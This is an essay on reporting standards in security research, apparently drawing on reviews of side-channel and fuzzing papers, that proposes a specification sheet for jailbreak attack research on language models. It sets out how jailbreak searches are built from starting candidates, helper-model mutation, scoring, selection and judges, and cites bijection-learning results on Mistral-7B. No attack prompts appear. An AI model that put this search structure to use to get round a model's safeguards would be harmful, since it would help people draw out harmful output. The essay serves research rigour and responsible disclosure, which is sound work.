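A side-channel attack recovers secret data from a by-product of computation, such as the time a processor takes to read from memory. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 papers on such attacks published between 2014 and 2024 at eight leading security and computer-architecture conferences. They checked each paper for 19 kinds of flaw. Seven concern missing tests, four concern poor comparisons or flattering test conditions, and eight concern information a reader would need to repeat the experiment. They found at least one full flaw in 77 papers (92.8%) and an average of 5.72 full or partial flaws per paper.

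A partial flaw means that the information is incomplete, or so scattered or implicit that only an informed reader could work it out. Fayolle and colleagues call such information "underspecified", and found at least one case in 76 papers (91.6%). These are their counts for five kinds of missing information:

| Information | Papers that needed it | Absent | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, materials or documentation | 83 | 41 | 20 |
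| Number of samples the attack needs | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| How the authors calculated or corrected errors | 68 | 11 | 11 |
| Protocol for a covert channel | 53 | 1 | 19 |
| Details of a classifier | 25 | 2 | 11 |

A covert channel is a side channel that two programs use to pass hidden messages. Only one paper left out its protocol altogether, but 19 gave only part of theirs, for example by omitting how the sender and receiver synchronise. The pattern for classifiers is similar. Authors seem to remember to describe a procedure but leave the description incomplete. A jailbreak paper has the same gap if it names its selection step but doesn't give the rule for ties.

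Error rates in this field are as ambiguous as attack success rates (ASRs). Some authors count the positions at which the received message differs from the original, while others count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one message into the other. Suppose a program sends 10101010, and the receiver misses the first bit and picks up a stray 1 at the end, recording 01010101. The error rate is 100% by the first method, because every position is wrong, but 25% by the second, because only two edits separate the eight-bit messages.

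Unfair comparisons were the most common problem. Of the 52 papers whose comparisons Fayolle and colleagues could assess, 35 compared attacks unfairly, mostly by quoting raw figures that other researchers had obtained on different hardware or under different conditions. Fayolle and colleagues did not count two other papers that disclosed that their comparisons were unfair.

These counts may be too low. Fayolle and colleagues resolved doubtful cases in the authors' favour, and they didn't treat a detail as missing if the paper pointed to released code for it. They browsed that code without running it.

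### Fuzzing

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. They then ran experiments to test whether such problems matter, mainly by comparing AFL, a popular fuzzer, with AFLFast, a newer one based on it.

The starting input greatly affected the results. When both fuzzers started from an empty file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashing inputs in one program and AFL found 448. When they started from a small valid file, the medians were 24 and 23. The time limit could even reverse the ranking. In another test on the same program, AFLFast led after 6 hours, with a median of 4 crashes to AFL's 0, but AFL led after 24 hours, with 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant.

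Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, later reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023, which they picked at random from 289 at top conferences. The two reviews give a rough picture of how reporting changed:

| Missing from the paper | Klees and colleagues, 32 papers | Schloegel and colleagues, 150 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 17 (53%) | 21 (14%) |
| Statistical test | 32 (100%) | 94 (63%) |
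| Any measure of variation between runs | 29 (91%) | 109 (73%) |
| Details of the starting inputs | 19 (59%) | 75 (50%) |

Authors improved most at reporting how many trials they ran, which takes one number, and least at reporting their starting inputs, which requires releasing the files or explaining how they made them. In a jailbreak search, the equivalent of the starting inputs is the first set of candidates.

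The percentages are only roughly comparable because the two reviews selected papers and defined categories differently. It is also unclear how much of the improvement the first review caused. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All! (2021)*, published between the two, found that no fuzzing proposal it examined strictly followed all the recommended practices.

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce claims from eight papers and couldn't fully support them. One of the papers introduced MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. The released code lowered a memory limit for one of the tested programs, which made crashes from memory exhaustion easier to trigger. The paper didn't mention the change, and MemLock found the claimed crashes only with the lower limit. An artifact evaluation committee had already given the code a "reusable" badge.

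### What conferences check

Artifact evaluation committees are conferences' main check on reporting, but many papers never go through one. Of the 289 fuzzing papers, 103 had no access to artifact evaluation, and another 107 had access but earned no badge, either because the authors didn't take part or because the artifact failed. Two of the conferences also offered to reproduce papers' results, but only 16 of the 57 eligible papers had their results reproduced.

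Access to code has since improved. By 2025, all eight conferences in Fayolle and colleagues' review offered artifact evaluation. The share of papers without code fell as conferences introduced it, though the timing alone doesn't show that artifact evaluation caused the drop. More than half of papers at architecture conferences still came without code afterward. Fayolle and colleagues suggest making evaluation mandatory or giving authors stronger incentives to take part.

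Conferences could catch omissions like MemLock's by asking authors to state each setting in a fixed place, where an evaluator could compare it with the code.

### Proposals for jailbreak research

Jailbreak researchers have proposed their own reporting rules. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* recommends that authors list the configurations they tested with the ASR of each, and report the best and mean ASR, the variant sensitivity and the union.

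Nguyen and colleagues propose a "minimum record for reproduction". Authors would identify every request and save every prompt and response in order, including failed calls, retries and the decision that ended each search. They would count calls to the target, the helper models and the judge separately. The record also includes a baseline with the same budget as the attack, and repeated runs of the whole experiment, since 100 responses from one run don't count as 100 repeated runs. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to have all of these records themselves, and their study doesn't document any saved histories of the attempts at each request.

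Chouldechova and colleagues want authors to begin by stating the success criterion $s$, the population of requests $\mathcal{D}$ and the attacker's conditions $\mathcal{C}$ that define an attack's probability of success. They call the three together a probabilistic threat model:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}).$$

An experiment uses a judge in place of $s$ and a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$. If authors specify $s$ and $\mathcal{D}$ as well as these substitutes, readers can consider how much the substitutes differ from the originals.

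Chouldechova and colleagues also want authors to report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack. They cite a case in which Claude 2.1 responded safely in an unusual way. A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified these responses as harmful, but rarely made that error with other models.

These proposals cover how success is measured more thoroughly than how the attack searches. For the attack itself, Nguyen and colleagues ask mainly for the code version, numerical settings and any inserted examples, so a paper could meet these requirements and still leave a tie-breaking rule only in the code.

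Klees and colleagues' account of fuzzing is a better model for specifying the search. They describe a fuzzer as a loop of six functions, which create the starting inputs, decide when to stop, choose an input, mutate it, run it and decide whether to keep the result. Defining each function turns this conceptual loop into a specification. A jailbreak search also needs definitions of the aggregation rule and of which response goes to the final judge.

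### A specification sheet

The sheet below combines these proposals. None of the named sources requests the details marked "Synthesis" in this form. Most are choices that caused problems when researchers rebuilt or re-ran attacks, or that evolutionary computation researchers found missing from papers.

| Field | What the authors state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What counts as success, which requests the conclusion covers, and what the attacker can see and change | Chouldechova and colleagues |
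| Requests | The exact list, its source, and how the authors chose it | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Target and date | Model version, system prompt, sampling settings and length limit; provider and dates of the first and last query | Nguyen and colleagues; provider and dates follow JailbreakBench |
| First candidates | Their text or the procedure that made them; whether the search scores them, and whether it starts afresh for each request | Klees and colleagues for the text or procedure; the rest is synthesis |
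| Mutation | What changes, how often and into what; for a helper model, its version, settings, instructions and inputs | Synthesis |
| Scoring | The scorer and its scale, the number of responses per candidate, and whether the search reuses old scores | Nguyen and colleagues for the scorer; the rest is synthesis |
| Selection | Which candidates compete, how many survive, and the rules for ties, duplicates and invalid candidates | Synthesis |
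| Stopping | The attempt budget and every stopping condition; when the program checks each one, and what a restart resets | Nguyen and colleagues for the budget and conditions; the rest is synthesis |
| Returned response | Which response goes to the final judge; whether it is the saved response or a new one | Nguyen and colleagues for which response; the rest is synthesis |
| Aggregation | How attempts become one result per request, and how results become an ASR | Chouldechova and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues |
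| Judge | Version, instructions, settings, score calculation and threshold; error rates for each target and attack | Nguyen and colleagues; Chouldechova and colleagues for the separate error rates |
| Retries and failures | A log of failed calls; how many retries the program makes, whether they use up the budget, and how failures affect the ASR | Nguyen and colleagues for the log; the rest is synthesis |
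| Randomness | Random seeds, number of complete runs, and variation between runs | Nguyen and colleagues; Klees and colleagues |
| Cost | Separate counts of calls to the target, helper models and judge, with response lengths | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Baseline and configurations | ASR of the unmodified requests with the same budget; every configuration tested, with its ASR | Nguyen and colleagues; Maple and colleagues |
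| Artifacts | Location and version of code and logs; the file that implements each field | Fayolle and colleagues for code and documentation; the file for each field is synthesis |
| Withheld material | What the authors withheld and why; who may see it and how to apply | Fayolle and colleagues for disclosing that code is withheld; the rest is synthesis |

Each entry should be a value, a rule or a pointer to a particular file. "Default settings" is acceptable only if the values follow. Authors can write "not applicable", for example for selection in a single-pass attack, if they give a reason.

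### The slogan search, filled in

In the earlier slogan search, a program writes four slogans per round and one reader sees the result. Suppose the company is a bakery, and every slogan joins an opening to an ending from these lists. The internal scorer uses the points.

| Position | Opening | Points | Ending | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh bread | 0.2 | daily | 0.1 |
| 2 | Warm bread | 0.6 | at dawn | 0.3 |
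| 3 | Plain bread | 0.2 | for all | 0.2 |
| 4 | Cheap bread | 0.1 | since 1950 | 0.2 |

The completed sheet reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The program can find a slogan that this reader accepts, without seeing the reader's verdicts during the search |
| Requests | One: a slogan for the bakery |
| Target and date | Not applicable, because no model responds to the slogans |
| First candidates | In order: "Plain bread for all", "Fresh bread daily", "Cheap bread since 1950", "Cheap bread daily". The program scores them, and they count as round 1 |
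| Mutation | Each parent produces two slogans, one with the next opening on the list and then one with the next ending. After position 4 comes position 1 |
| Scoring | Add the points for the opening and the ending. Score every slogan once, including duplicates |
| Selection | The two highest scorers in the latest round become the parents, highest first. The slogan written earlier wins a tie. Duplicates stay in |
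| Stopping | After round 3, whatever the scores |
| Returned response | The highest-scoring slogan from all rounds. The slogan written earlier wins a tie |
| Aggregation | One returned slogan gives one success or failure |
| Judge | One reader, who accepts a slogan only if it names a time of day |
| Retries and failures | Not applicable, because every combination is valid and the reader always answers |
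| Randomness | None, so one run is enough |
| Cost | 12 scores and one question to the reader |
| Baseline and configurations | The best first candidate, "Plain bread for all", fails. The authors tested one configuration |
| Artifacts | The two lists and this sheet |
| Withheld material | Nothing |

Two people who follow this sheet separately will write the same twelve slogans in the same order:

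| Round | Slogans and scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | Plain bread for all (0.4), Fresh bread daily (0.3), Cheap bread since 1950 (0.3), Cheap bread daily (0.2) |
| 2 | Cheap bread for all (0.3), Plain bread since 1950 (0.4), Warm bread daily (0.7), Fresh bread at dawn (0.5) |
| 3 | Plain bread daily (0.3), Warm bread at dawn (0.9), Warm bread at dawn (0.9), Fresh bread for all (0.4) |

The program returns "Warm bread at dawn", and the reader accepts it. If an entry were missing, a careful person could easily fill the gap with a different rule:

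| Missing detail | A different but reasonable choice | Scores calculated | Slogan returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12 | Warm bread at dawn | Success |
| Ties | The newer slogan wins | 12 | Warm bread since 1950 | Failure |
| Stopping | Stop after a round that reaches 0.7 | 8 | Warm bread daily | Failure |
| Duplicates | Discard them without replacement | 11 | Warm bread at dawn | Success |
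| What counts as a round, and which rounds the result can come from | Run three rounds after the first four slogans, and return the best of the last round | 16 | Warm bread for all | Failure |

The tie in round 1 matters even though both slogans score only 0.3, because "Fresh bread daily", unlike "Cheap bread since 1950", leads to the winning slogan within two rounds.

The two programs match exactly because nothing in the search is random. If a language model wrote the slogans, the programs would behave only similarly, even if both people worked from a complete sheet.

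### Filling in the sheet mechanically

Authors can comply with a reporting rule without improving the experiment. Klees and colleagues recommended statistical tests, and 55 of the 150 papers in the later review used the Mann–Whitney U test, but 22 of those used it with five or fewer trials. The test uses only the order of the results. If two equally good fuzzers each run three times, their results can interleave in 20 equally likely ways. In two of these, all of one fuzzer's results are better than all of the other's, so even a perfect separation has a 10% probability of arising by chance. With three trials per fuzzer, the test therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the difference.

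Reviewers' expectations can also encourage authors to produce numbers for their own sake. Many fuzzing papers count CVEs, the identifiers for publicly reported software vulnerabilities, as evidence of practical impact. Schloegel and colleagues examined 339 CVEs, six of which referred to the same bug. They found that only 43% were valid and had been fixed or acknowledged by developers, although another 26% could not yet be inspected.

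A sheet with blanks for values is harder to fill in mechanically than a list of boxes to tick. A reader who sees "three trials" can tell that's too few, but learns nothing from a tick beside "statistical test". Reviewers could also use Fayolle and colleagues' grades, which separate missing entries from incomplete and unclear ones. Those grades depend on what a paper claims, so a paper about a feature of one Apple chip isn't at fault for testing only that chip.

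A stronger check is to ask someone outside the team to build the search from the sheet and run it on a harmless task. If the outsider's candidates differ from the team's in a way that randomness can't explain, an entry is probably missing or ambiguous. This would take much less time than replicating the full experiment, and it wouldn't involve any attack prompts.

### The cost of testing configurations

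Testing every configuration can be impractical. Five settings with four values each give 1,024 configurations, so testing 100 requests once on each requires 102,400 responses from the target model.

Authors could instead start from their main configuration and change one setting at a time, which would take only 16 configurations but could miss interactions between settings. In Maple and colleagues' tests of bijection learning on Mistral-7B, adding a second translation example cut the ASR to zero under one alphabet setting but barely changed it under another. Someone who varied the number of examples under only one alphabet setting would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

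The sheet doesn't require a full grid, only a list of the configurations that the authors ran, including those from pilot tests.

When money is short, it is probably better spent on repeating the main comparison than on adding configurations. In one of Klees and colleagues' tests, the fuzzer AFLFast found a median of 51 crashes and the fuzzer AFL found 39, but the difference was not statistically significant even after 30 runs of each. A jailbreak paper that runs each attack once has even less basis for ranking attacks with similar scores.

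### Precise descriptions of poor measurements

A complete sheet can describe an invalid measurement, as Chouldechova and colleagues' "hibiscus" example shows. A real case is the fuzzer AFL's exact definition of a "unique" crash, which treats two crashing inputs as the same if they exercise the same parts of the program. Another team could replicate the count of unique crashes perfectly and still have a poor measure of bugs. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 unique crashes from one program and found that nine fixes dealt with all of them. They also found that AFLFast produced many more unique crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run.

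No reporting format can rule out invalid measurements, but a filled-in sheet makes some of them easier to spot. If the claim is about useful help with harmful requests and the judge only looks for refusal phrases, readers can see the mismatch by comparing the two entries. The judge's error rates for each target and attack would reveal subtler problems. Measuring them requires people to label responses, so this may be the most expensive field to complete properly.

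### What can be public when the prompts are not

The most serious objection is that a complete sheet could help someone misuse the attack. But the fields don't all carry the same risk, and authors who withhold their prompts can still publish most of the sheet:

| Field | Usually safe to publish | Restrict if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, target and date, stopping, aggregation, retries and failures, randomness, cost | Everything | |
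| Requests | Source, categories and number | Text of the most hazardous requests |
| First candidates | Number, origin and length | Text |
| Mutation | What changes and how often; the helper model and its settings | Templates and the helper model's instructions |
| Scoring and selection | All numerical rules, including those for ties and invalid candidates | The scorer's instructions |
| Judge | Success criterion, threshold and error rates | Instructions, if developers could tune a model against them |
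| Baseline and configurations | Number tested, with the best, mean and union ASR | Settings of the most effective configurations |
| Artifacts | Result, number of calls and reason for stopping for each request | Code, prompts and responses |

This division is also a synthesis, and nobody has shown how much protection it would give. The public entries would let readers interpret the ASR and check whether a comparison is fair. To replicate the attack, readers would need controlled access to the remaining entries, including the first candidates and the mutation instructions, which are essential to the search. An attack suited to severe hazards may call for more restrictions.

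Authors can make the restricted material easier to check by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does. Researchers who later get access can then confirm that they have the original study's prompts. Authors could also publish a complete record of the search on a harmless task, so that anyone could test an implementation of the selection and stopping rules against it.

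Fayolle and colleagues advise authors who withhold code for ethical reasons to say so. The entry for withheld material should also state which person or organisation decides on access requests, what criteria they use and how long they will keep the files.
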